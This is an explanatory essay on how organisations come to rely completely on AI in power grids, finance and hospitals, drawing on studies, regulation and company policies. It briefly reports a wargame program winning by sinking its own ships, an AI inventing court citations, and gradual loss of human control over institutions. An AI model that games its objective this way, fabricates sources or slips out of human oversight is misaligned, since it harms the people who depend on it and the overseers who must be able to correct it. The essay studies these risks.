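# Preventing complete reliance on AI decisions in critical systems

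## What it means to rely wholly on AI in a critical system

A critical system is one whose failure would widely disrupt society, such as a power grid, a payment network or a hospital. The organisations that run these systems have automated parts of them for decades, mostly with controllers that follow fixed rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends automation to work that used to require human judgement, such as forecasting the next day's electricity demand, reading a scan or deciding whether a payment looks fraudulent. Some AI systems only advise staff, while others send instructions directly to equipment.

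Relying wholly on AI brings two dangers. Staff may accept what the AI produces without checking it, so that its errors pass directly into the service. Over the years they may also lose the ability to do the work without the AI, and then nobody can switch it off even after noticing the errors. People disagree about how to prevent this. Some would leave the final decision to humans. Some would make developers disclose how they trained their systems and label AI-generated content. Others would depend on AI only once it has passed its tests. Still others would build in limits and fallbacks (rehearsed ways to keep a service running without the AI) that work even when nobody is watching closely. Comparing these positions requires more exact terms than "trust", which can mean several different things.

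### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Reliance means acting on a system's output, whereas trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the system. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews several decades of research on the subject and applies it to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. It treats overreliance as a behaviour. Overreliance means relying on a system more than its actual performance warrants, for example by adopting a wrong output or handing over a task that should have stayed with a human.

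How much people rely on a system often doesn't match how much they trust it. A control-room operator may distrust a forecasting program but use its forecast anyway because the shift is short of staff. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the motives for reliance that have little to do with trust. Training that makes operators more sceptical may therefore not change their behaviour.

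The opposite error, underreliance, also causes harm. An operator who ignores a good forecast may waste fuel or leave the grid short of power. The sensible aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual reliability in each case. Suppose a demand forecast is accurate on 98 days out of 100 and fails mainly in heatwaves unlike any in its training data. If an operator trusts it equally every day, that trust may fit the forecast's average reliability but will be far too high during those heatwaves.

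Experimenters usually study reliance by asking a person for an answer, showing the AI's advice, and asking again. One common measure, the switch fraction, is the share of cases in which people drop their first answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates there is a finer one, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an operator expects peak demand of 900 megawatts, the AI predicts 1,000, and the operator settles on 975, the weight is 75 ÷ 100, or 0.75. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means the person adopted it entirely. Neither measure shows overreliance by itself, since a weight of 0.75 is reasonable if the AI is usually closer to the truth. The experimenter also has to know when the AI was wrong and look at those cases separately.

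Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such measures fail with LLMs. A conversation runs over many turns, an answer can be partly right, and the AI may shape how a person frames the problem before the person makes any decision to record. For example, an operator who asks a chatbot a dozen questions while diagnosing a fault has no "first estimate" to measure from.

### When reliance becomes complete

Overreliance concerns particular decisions. Complete reliance is a condition of a whole organisation, and the definition used here is a working one, made for the present discussion and not taken from the literature. Reliance is complete when three things hold together:

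- the AI's output settles the action;
- nobody checks it against independent information;
- there is no working way to do the job without it.

Many checks that look sound on paper are not independent. Suppose an AI recommends power-station outputs based on a demand forecast, and the operator compares its recommendation with a screen that runs on the same forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the two will still agree. The measured frequency of the grid, which drops when consumption exceeds generation, would be an independent check. A check must also be working, and a manual procedure in a binder does not count if nobody on the shift has ever carried it out.

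An organisation can come to rely wholly on AI without overrelying on it in any single decision. If the AI is nearly always right, each act of following it may be justified, even as the organisation loses the ability to manage without it. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar distinction between overreliance, a failure of judgement in a given instance, and overdependence, a lasting pattern of substituting the machine's processes for one's own, and note that either can occur without the other. Overdependence deserves separate attention in critical systems because even an accurate AI can become unavailable, for example through a cyberattack or a supplier's outage.

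### Degrees of delegation

How much an organisation has formally handed over to AI is another separate question. In a grid control room, for example, operators have to keep generation equal to consumption from minute to minute. An AI model uses the demand forecast, the weather and the state of the lines to recommend how much each power station should produce. It now recommends raising a gas plant's output from 200 to 260 megawatts. The control room could handle that recommendation in four ways.

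| Degree of delegation | What happens to the recommendation | What happens if the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | It appears on a screen; the operator decides on an instruction and sends it | The plant stays at 200 megawatts |
| The AI acts after approval | The AI prepares the instruction and sends it once the operator agrees | The plant stays at 200 megawatts |
| The AI acts unless vetoed | The AI sends the instruction after, say, two minutes, unless the operator stops it | The plant goes to 260 megawatts |
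| The AI acts alone | The AI sends the instruction at once; the operator can read about it in a log | The plant goes to 260 megawatts |

These steps are simplified for this example, and human-factors researchers such as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens have used more elaborate models. The largest change is between approval and veto. An inattentive operator delays the AI's action under an approval rule, which is what people usually mean by a "human in the loop", but lets it proceed under a veto rule.

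The formal degree does not determine how far people rely on the AI. If an operator approves 300 instructions in a shift without reading them, the AI has made all 300 decisions, whatever the rules require. People may rely far less than completely on an AI that acts alone if engineers compare its results with separate measurements and the crew regularly runs the station by hand. Inaction can also be unsafe at the advisory end of the table. If demand is climbing and the AI recommends nothing, an operator who waits for a recommendation will wait too long.

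### How overreliance grows

That last case is one of the two forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid over other evidence or to miss what the aid does not flag. Researchers call the resulting mistakes errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the operator cuts a plant's output because the AI recommends it, even though the frequency meter shows that the grid needs more power. In an error of omission, the operator does not look at an overheating transmission line because the AI raises no alarm.

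Omissions are harder to guard against because there is nothing on the screen to doubt. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) examines medical cases in which a model focuses on its assigned task and leaves out a safety-critical finding it could otherwise have reported. The paper predicts that a clinician who receives such a report will not find the missing item independently. This prediction relies on earlier research in which clinicians deferred to wrong advice. The extension to omissions is plausible, but following wrong advice is different from failing to notice that something is missing. A later section covers experiments on automation bias, which measure how often people make either error.

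A long run of success makes both errors more likely. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes automation complacency as a general expectation that the technology will work, without knowing whether it will. Staff need not be lazy to become complacent. If the AI in the control room errs once in a thousand recommendations and a proper check takes two minutes, staff spend about 33 hours checking for each error they find. Any manager would be tempted to use those hours for something else. But that one error could black out a city, and an operator cannot tell beforehand which recommendation will be wrong.

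Operators who stop checking also begin to lose situational awareness, their running knowledge of what the system is doing and where it is heading. Setting the outputs by hand teaches an operator which station is slow to respond this week and which line is close to its limit. An operator who watches an AI set them has no need to find out, and when an alarm sounds, must work this out before doing anything useful.

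Deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task, develops more slowly than a lapse in attention and lasts longer. A visible failure may make an operator attentive again within a day, but it cannot bring back a skill that has gone unused for years. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* calls deskilling a vicious cycle. As people lose the skill to take over, they take over less often and so practise less.

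*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds the same pattern emerging with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The studies it collects report fading skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance for abnormalities. Experience protects people only partly. Experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced software developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. A veteran grid operator dealing with large batteries for the first time would be in a similar position.

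Few people worry that calculators have slowed mental arithmetic, and Ibrahim and colleagues give three reasons: calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and the stakes of an error are usually low. At least the third reason does not apply to running a grid. Ibrahim and colleagues think the first two do not apply to LLMs, because the models are not reliably correct and the abilities at risk include critical thinking, which people need to judge the models' answers.

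### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic statement of the problem, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process may "expand rather than eliminate" the problems with its human operator.

The argument begins with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and tries to design the operator out. Human error remains, because the designer's own mistakes become a major source of operating problems. The designer also automates the tasks that are easy to specify and leaves the operator with the rest, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks" (quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018). These remaining tasks tend to be hard, because a designer who could have foreseen the situation and written down the right response would have automated them too.

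The operator must now watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching for long periods when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that operators no longer practise in their ordinary work. Bainbridge singled out the fine control of "gain and timing", which is how large a correction to make and when. In the control room, that means knowing how far and how early to raise the output of a station that takes several minutes to respond. An operator who has only monitored for some years may no longer have this skill. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than the old manual job required on a normal day.

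A plant that rarely needs its operators has to train them more, because the work no longer trains them. This runs against the usual business case for automation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly describes Bainbridge's leading irony, that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

Bainbridge's paper argues from process control rather than from measurements, and it gives no rate at which skills fade. It also assumes that people once did every automated task by hand. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post that summarises the paper and shares its title, points out that many current systems have been automatic from the start, so their operators never had manual skills to lose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that people who begin their careers with AI agents may never learn what they need to know to intervene.

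Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, also changes the operator's job. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), it moves workers from producing things to checking what the AI produces, and the ability to check probably erodes without practice. A grid engineer who no longer writes switching plans (the sequences for taking lines in and out of service) will eventually become worse at judging the plans an AI writes.

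Bainbridge wrote about machines that handled routine work and left the unusual cases to people. A serious objection is that if AI comes to handle the unusual cases better than people do, fewer will be left to people, and the irony she described will lose much of its force. Ibrahim and colleagues answer that a more capable system's errors are more convincing and so harder to detect, and that law and society will go on requiring human oversight. The first point is stronger, but it does not show that total harm would rise, because convincing errors may also be much rarer. The objection does not cover emergencies in which the AI itself is faulty, compromised or switched off. Better performance by the AI does not help the people who then have to work without it, and it leaves them with less practice.

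### What the incident record can tell

There is little direct evidence of how common overreliance is. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to count cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI. They gave the title and description of each of 1,339 incidents to three language models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with identical instructions. The models were to include cases in which people followed AI without adequate verification, grew inattentive because they trusted it, or let it decide alone where human judgement was necessary. They were to exclude purely technical failures, privacy violations, and scams in which criminals used AI to deceive their victims. An incident counted only if all three models agreed, which left 147 cases, or 11 per cent.

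In a typical professional case from the paper, lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that an LLM had invented.

To test the labels, one of the researchers coded 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' votes, and agreed with the models on 78. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.53, which the researchers describe as moderate. The sample was supposed to contain 50 incidents with the overreliance label and 50 without, yet the published results give the models' share of positive labels as 37 per cent. Taken at face value, the results also suggest that the models undercounted, because the human coder found overreliance in about 11 of the 63 incidents they had left unlabelled. If the same error rates held across the whole database, the human coder would have marked about 310 incidents, roughly twice the models' total of 147. Because the sample is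 small and the discrepancy is unexplained, 310 is not a better estimate, but it is a reason to treat 147 as a rough figure. The researchers limit the labels to describing trends and ask for more human coders before anyone draws stronger conclusions.

Even perfect labels would not show how often people overrely on AI. The database records incidents but not total uses, so the 147 incidents cannot be converted into a rate. An incident is recorded only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and reports it, and a lawyer's use of invented citations is more likely to make the news than a maintenance crew's misplaced trust in AI. An operator who approves everything unread creates no incident as long as the AI happens to be right, although this is how complacency starts. A rising count may reflect wider use of AI or more interest from journalists. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that the known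 harms are often isolated cases, and attribute the lack of evidence partly to a lack of good measures. That is fair, but without those measures the size of the problem is unknown, and their absence is not evidence that it is large.

### How far reliance has gone in utilities

Regulators of electricity, gas and water also know little about how the companies they oversee use AI. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that power generators use AI to bid into electricity markets, operate plants, predict maintenance needs and detect wildfires. As of August 2026, no state utility commission in the United States had issued guidance on the use of AI in utility operations. Only Arizona's commission had opened a formal examination, asking utilities how they used AI in forecasting, procurement and planning.

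New York went further on 17 September 2026, when its Public Service Commission voted to make the state's utilities report on their AI use twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the growing uses. The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, acknowledged that AI may in some instances bring New Yorkers net benefits. Dennis DiBari, of the state's Department of Public Service, said that a possible failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure "represents a new risk category". The utilities had 60 days to file their first reports, and the commission intends to use them to decide what regulation it needs. Walton's headline, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (2026), highlights the regulators' concern with dependency, as distinct from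 error.

In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator for a similar review. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), Tong is certain that utilities use AI, although the extent of that use is not public. In their petition, he and the consumer counsel asked for details of each system, the outside vendors involved and the level of human oversight.

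None of this establishes that any utility relies completely on AI. Inspection and outage modelling, as the New York regulators describe them, could be at the advisory end of the scale, with staff still deciding what to do about a damaged pole or a predicted outage. Plant operation and market bidding can be much closer to direct control, and Mondaq notes that it is an open question whether an AI-driven decision that breaches grid reliability standards exposes a company to the same enforcement as a human one. In finance, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms' use of AI in 2026, and the results bear on shared dependence. A regulator can use an inventory of a utility's systems and questions about oversight to find out where AI is in use and who is supposed to check it. The regulator would have to ask separately whether staff could still run the network with the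 AI switched off, and preferably watch them do it.

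## The case for leaving the final decision to people

The most familiar answer to these dangers is to let AI advise and leave the decision to a person. A grid operator may use an AI's forecast, and a doctor may use its reading of a scan, but a person must approve any important action. The better arguments for this approach would still apply if the AI were more accurate than people on most days.

One argument for leaving the final decision to people is that somebody has to answer for it. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, note that when a financial supervisor makes a mistake, the authority can retrain, dismiss or even prosecute them. The bank can also appeal, and the supervisor then has to explain the decision in court. An AI has no job to lose, and it may be unable to give reasons that a judge can follow. In the worst crises,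 governments may also have to set aside existing law or move large sums from some citizens to others, and Danielsson and Uthemann argue that only political leaders have the legitimacy to do so. Greater accuracy would not give an AI that legitimacy. Critics object that requiring a person to sign off can shift blame onto them without giving them control, which a later section discusses.

People can also notice when an objective no longer fits the situation. Danielsson and Uthemann recall EURISKO, a program that won a naval wargame in the 1980s by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. Nobody had told it not to do this, but a human admiral would have known without being told. In finance, firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day they try to survive. In a control room, an AI told to minimise fuel costs might keep saving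 fuel as a storm approaches, when an experienced operator would pay for extra reserve. This depends on the operator being attentive, and a later section discusses how often reviewers notice errors.

Authority is also easier to give away than to take back. An organisation that lets AI decide will gradually lose skills, rewrite its procedures around the software and sign contracts that depend on it. Reversing these changes takes years, but an emergency may allow only hours. This is a reason for caution early on, before anyone has evidence of harm. The argument is weaker where staff regularly practise a manual alternative, because the organisation can still return to it.

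Supporters disagree about how much authority to withhold from AI. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI that pursues objectives people set, AI that also adapts to changes in its environment, and AI that develops its own objectives. It calls the last kind fully autonomous when it runs without responsible human oversight, and argues for banning it permanently because some of the reasons against it do not depend on AI's present weaknesses. That ban would not be enough for critical systems, because it would not cover an AI that ran a power grid alone, adjusting to the weather while pursuing objectives that engineers had set. Keeping the final decision with people requires a stricter rule, with a human in the loop for the AI's important actions.

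### From routine tasks to a financial crisis

Danielsson and Uthemann also explain how an organisation could lose control of its decisions without choosing to. They begin with two kinds of financial regulation. Microprudential regulation covers daily matters such as fraud, consumer protection and a single bank's risk management. Macroprudential regulation aims to prevent and resolve crises across the whole financial system. They assess how well AI suits various tasks, and three of their examples show how much conditions differ.

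| Task | Data to learn from | Objectives | Who decides | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fraud and checking compliance | Ample | Clear | One authority | Small |
| Resolving the failure of a small bank | Limited | Clear | Mostly one authority | Moderate |
| Handling a global systemic crisis | Very rare or unavailable | Complex and conflicting | Many authorities in several countries | Very severe |

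A financial authority would sensibly start by using AI for fraud and compliance. Staff review the AI's advice at first, then come to accept it after finding it right many times. The AI also costs much less than the people it replaces, so senior managers welcome it and give it harder work. Each expansion of its role is based on real success, but success at catching fraud is poor evidence that it can handle a banking panic.

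An AI has little relevant data to draw on in a financial crisis. The typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, and past crises differ in their details. In 2008 a main channel of the crisis was the packaging of risky American mortgages into complex securities, and regulators learned only afterwards which data would have revealed the danger. Officials have often escaped crises by doing something new, as Sweden's central bank did in 1992 when it separated good bank assets from bad ones. An AI is built to respond when asked for advice, however, so it may recommend a course of action with the same confidence it shows about fraud.

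Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that limiting AI to an advisory role would keep decisions with people. Officials who have come to rely on it may have no other way to analyse the system, and if it offers one sensible-looking option and one disastrous one, they will find it hard to refuse the first. Switching the AI off may also be impossible, because it performs vital functions. In effect, they write, "AI becomes the decision-maker whether we want it or not". Their argument supports human control, but it implies that officials need a second source of analysis as well as the right to say no. Danielsson and Uthemann advise authorities to consult several AI vendors on important questions.

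This argument is a chain of reasoning, and Danielsson and Uthemann offer no case in which a regulator's reliance on AI led to a crisis. In the 2024 revision of their paper they report, on anecdotal evidence, that most authorities used AI for routine forecasting, basic analysis and simple data processing. Their view that AI is bad at extrapolation and nuance also dates from then, and newer models have weakened it. There are still few past crises to learn from, but Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that this limits human officials too. Unjustified confidence is not inevitable either, since many AI systems can estimate their own accuracy and a regulator could require those estimates. The first step of the argument is the strongest because it does not depend on the AI being weak. Sensible people will come to trust an AI that succeeds at frequent, well-understood tasks, and they will then trust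 it in situations where nobody has tested it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry from one institution to society as a whole. It argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small handovers, without any AI seizing power. For example, a bank might automate its lending decisions because its competitors have done so, or a ministry might automate its casework to shorten the queue. Either step may be reasonable and even improve the service.

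The danger is that, together, the steps remove people's leverage over institutions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that power is spread as widely as it is today partly because economies, states and cultures need people's labour, thinking and consent. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and citizens can vote a government out. If AI can replace people in each of these roles, these threats become weaker and institutions have less reason to serve human interests. A bank that kept its human loan officers while its rivals automated would bear the extra cost and hardly slow the trend. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for international coordination and comprehensive regulation, among other measures.

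The main objection is that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes this point in criticising two of them. If progress stopped while institutions still needed people for part of the work, those people would keep some bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues already partly answer this by concluding that people could lose influence without any single transformative advance. Slow progress would then only delay the outcome, but a lasting halt would leave the society-wide prediction without much support. The dispute matters less for a single power grid, because deskilling does not depend on further progress in AI.

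### How experts rate overreliance

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks in a three-round Delphi study. In this type of survey, participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Every expert chose the three risks that concerned them most, and "overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth. It ranked twentieth for severity, which experts rated only for risks they knew well.

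Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. Risks outside a person's own field may seem more vivid, or experts may care about harms that the severity scale measures poorly. The scale also covered harm only up to 2030, which may be too soon for the effects of deskilling to show.

The experts gave all 24 risks, including the low-ranked ones, at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. These percentages deserve caution because the participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and earlier research has found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

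The category is also broad. It combines emotional dependence on chatbots with the misuse of AI in medical emergencies, while delegating key decisions to AI comes under another heading, loss of human agency. The study therefore contains no rating of overreliance in power grids or payment systems. The closest result is for health care, which the experts rated highly vulnerable to overreliance, at four on a five-point scale. In written comments, one expert described a process that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing" and is very hard to reverse once institutions have adopted it. Another feared that society would depend so heavily on huge numbers of interacting AI agents that it could not turn them off to diagnose a problem, which is close to what Danielsson and Uthemann predict for financial authorities.

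### Human oversight in law and official guidance

The European Union wrote a form of this view into its AI Act of 2024. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Developers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

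Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. An AI that acts unless an operator vetoes it could comply, provided the operator can really intervene. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The requirement that operators be aware of automation bias is also modest, since they can know about the tendency and still give in to it.

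These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, including those in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

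CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, released more detailed advice for the operators of critical systems on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025). Their guidance, written with seven partners from North America, Europe and New Zealand, covers AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that controls physical processes such as the valves in a waterworks. The agencies judge that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. They also judge that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings, because such models can invent plausible but false information, which an operator might then act on.

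This judgment is narrower than a ban on AI in control rooms. "Safety" here means preventing physical harm to people, property or the environment. The agencies also say that LLMs typically work in the business part of a company, while the AI closer to the machinery is usually a predictive model trained on sensor data. The human involvement they recommend for those models depends on what the AI can do. If it only makes recommendations, such as when to service a generator, staff can put them through their existing procedure for approving changes. If it adjusts the controls itself, a fault may spread before anyone notices, so engineers should set thresholds at which a person must step in.

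CISA and ASD's ACSC also want people to be able to make the decisions they keep. They warn of deskilling and recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings or machine vibration. They also advise buyers to negotiate for control over when AI features are switched on or off. This is a practical answer to the worry about recovering authority, because an operator who cannot disable a supplier's AI has already lost some authority. All of this advice is voluntary.

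### Company policies

Microsoft has tried to build human control into the behaviour of its AI models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company released a 37-page draft code for its models on 14 September 2026. The code ranks above the policies of any business that deploys a model, and those policies rank above a user's instructions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that neither businesses nor users can override the code's requirements for human control. Models must accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and must stay within the scope that people have authorised. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains that a model must fail a task if it can finish it only by breaking the code.

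InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that, under Microsoft's draft, models should also discourage patterns of use that make people excessively dependent on them. One proposed test checks whether a model refuses to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user. Another checks whether a model stops a file transfer on request without undoing the completed part on its own initiative.

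When Microsoft published the draft, it had not trained any model on it. The company opened a six-week consultation and planned a revised version by the end of the year, to guide development from 2027. A model that followed the code perfectly would accept a shutdown command, but a hospital that could not treat patients without the model would still hesitate to give one.

Whether Amazon has a rule on approving AI-assisted changes is disputed. In March, Fortune (2026) described an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly said that more senior engineers would have to sign off such changes. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a *Financial Times* column carried by The Straits Times, describes the reported rule as applying to the work of junior and mid-level engineers. The email followed four serious failures of Amazon's shopping website in one week,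 one of which stopped customers checking out for about six hours. A second Fortune article (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, said that an internal document had at first listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone later deleted the reference.

Amazon denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its own systems let the engineer's error spread too widely, and that it has since updated its internal guidance. It did introduce mandatory peer review for access to live systems after an earlier interruption to one of its cloud services, which it attributes to badly configured access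 controls. It describes the review as a safeguard against a mistake that could happen with or without AI.

The reported sign-off rule is therefore weak evidence of what Amazon requires. The incident that Amazon admits is more informative. A person already had the final decision there and took the AI's bad advice. A second engineer might have caught the mistake, but only by checking the advice against something more reliable than the same outdated wiki.

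## The case for transparency about training and generated content

The Amazon engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated wiki. Anyone who knows that advice comes from such a source has a reason to check it. A second proposal for preventing blind trust is therefore to tell people more about the AI they work with. Its supporters want developers to disclose how they trained a system, and they want AI-generated material to be labeled.

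Supporters seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from several texts, it has four steps:

1. People trust an AI too much because they hold false beliefs about what it knows.
2. Learning how its developers trained it reveals its gaps and biases.
3. Marks on AI-generated content stop people from mistaking it for independent human evidence.
4. People who know these things rely on the AI more where it is strong and less where it is weak.

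Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) make nearly the whole case for transparency in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. They write that people tend to overtrust AI when its output looks authoritative or when time is short. Both conditions are common in a control room during an alarm. They argue that understanding a system's biases means examining its whole development, from the choice of data to the way an organisation deploys it. They also say that the European Union's labelling requirement may help protect against overreliance.

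Others have argued for individual transparency measures. For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) interviewed 21 people, most of whom had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, wanted regulation that would let people scrutinise a model's dataset and training without stopping companies from selling the model. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at MIT, objected to AI giving people information "as if it was a human". He was thinking of chatbots that pose as coaches, but the same problem arises when an AI-generated fault report reads as if a colleague wrote it. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of machine learning, said that people believe a respectable journalist partly because the journalist would retract a mistake, and he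 wondered how a chatbot could offer the same assurance. These interviews explain why transparency appeals to people who worry about AI, but they are not evidence that it works.

EU lawmakers gave a similar reason for the AI Act's transparency rules: organisations that use high-risk AI should be able to understand how it works, evaluate it and grasp its strengths and limitations (*Recital 72*, Mishcon de Reya).

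### Four things called transparency

People use the word "transparency" for at least four kinds of information. Each could correct a different false belief.

| What people learn | False belief in a control room | False belief on a trading desk |
|---|---|---|
| The training data and method | "The model has seen every kind of weather we get." | "The model has been through the 2008 crash," although its data begin in 2010 |
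| Whether AI generated the content | "An engineer inspected the transformer and wrote this report." | "Two analysts reached this view separately," although both used the same chatbot |
| The reasons for one output | "It wants more power because of the storm," although a sensor is faulty | "It is selling because of the company's results," although it is reacting to other sellers |
| Measured error rates | "It is 98 per cent accurate, so it will be 98 per cent accurate tonight." | "It is right on most days, so it will be right when prices swing." |

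Much writing on transparency groups several kinds of disclosure together. Zarifis and Cheng (2024), in *How to build trust in answers given by Generative AI*, studied consumers who ask AI for financial advice. Under "transparency and control" they include disclosing that a service uses AI, explaining how it does so, and being clear about both the training data and the use of customers' personal details. They treat accuracy separately. That grouping suits a company trying to win customers' confidence, but a bank choosing a model for its trading desk needs to consider each item separately. A supplier could disclose everything on the list without having measured how often its model is wrong.

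### A forecast for a cold night

Suppose a utility forecasts electricity demand with a model that its developers trained on five mild winters, in which the temperature never fell below −3°C. Tonight it will reach −12°C, and the model predicts a peak of 1,200 megawatts. Many homes in the region have heat pumps with electric backup heaters that switch on below about −8°C. Demand will therefore climb faster than anything in the training data would suggest. (The figures are invented.)

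A summary of the training data could alert the operator if it included the temperature range. A description such as "five years of hourly demand and weather records" would be true but too general to be useful. Once alerted, the operator could arrange extra reserve or look up demand on a similar night from before the training period. The summary would not show how large the error might be or its direction.

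A label would help less, because the operator already knows that the forecast comes from AI. It might matter for a second document. Suppose the evening briefing also gives a figure of 1,200 megawatts, and the operator takes this for the duty engineer's own estimate. If a label reveals that a chatbot wrote the briefing from the model's forecast, the operator can see that the second figure doesn't confirm the first, but still won't know that the forecast fails in the cold.

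An explanation of tonight's demand forecast might show that the model added 15 megawatts for every degree below freezing, or 180 megawatts in total. An operator who has worked through a hard winter may notice that the increase should get steeper once the backup heaters come on. A newer colleague will see that the model correctly links cold weather to higher demand and may trust the forecast more as a result.

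Of the kinds of transparency in this example, only the error rate gives the operator a number to act on. A model with an average error of 2 per cent might have an error of 1.5 per cent above freezing, 3 per cent between 0 and −3°C, and an unknown error below that because nobody has tested it there. Knowing about this gap alerts the operator to the risk on colder nights. If engineers then run the model on records from an older, colder winter and find that demand on such nights was 10 per cent above its forecasts, the operator can plan for about 1,320 megawatts when the model forecasts 1,200.

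Once the utility has found those older records, however, it would do better to retrain the model on some of them and keep the rest for testing. Disclosure may therefore be most useful to the engineers and buyers who have weeks to fix or reject a model, since the operator has perhaps an hour and is unlikely to spend it reading documentation.

### Why a general warning says little

Many AI products carry a notice that AI can make mistakes. This is true of every model, so it gives a user no help in deciding which model to rely on, or when. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has measured one way in which models differ. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives this definition of a model's "hallucination rate":

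hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. For the other questions in that group, the model gives a partial answer or says it does not know.

In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The same one-line warning would fit all four models, even though their rates differ widely.

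These rates are easily mistaken for the chance that a given answer is wrong, which also depends on how many questions a model gets right. Readers can estimate that chance by combining the published rates with the firm's net scores, which are the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Share of its right-or-wrong answers that are wrong |
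|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | about 2 | about 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | about 5 | about 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 21% |

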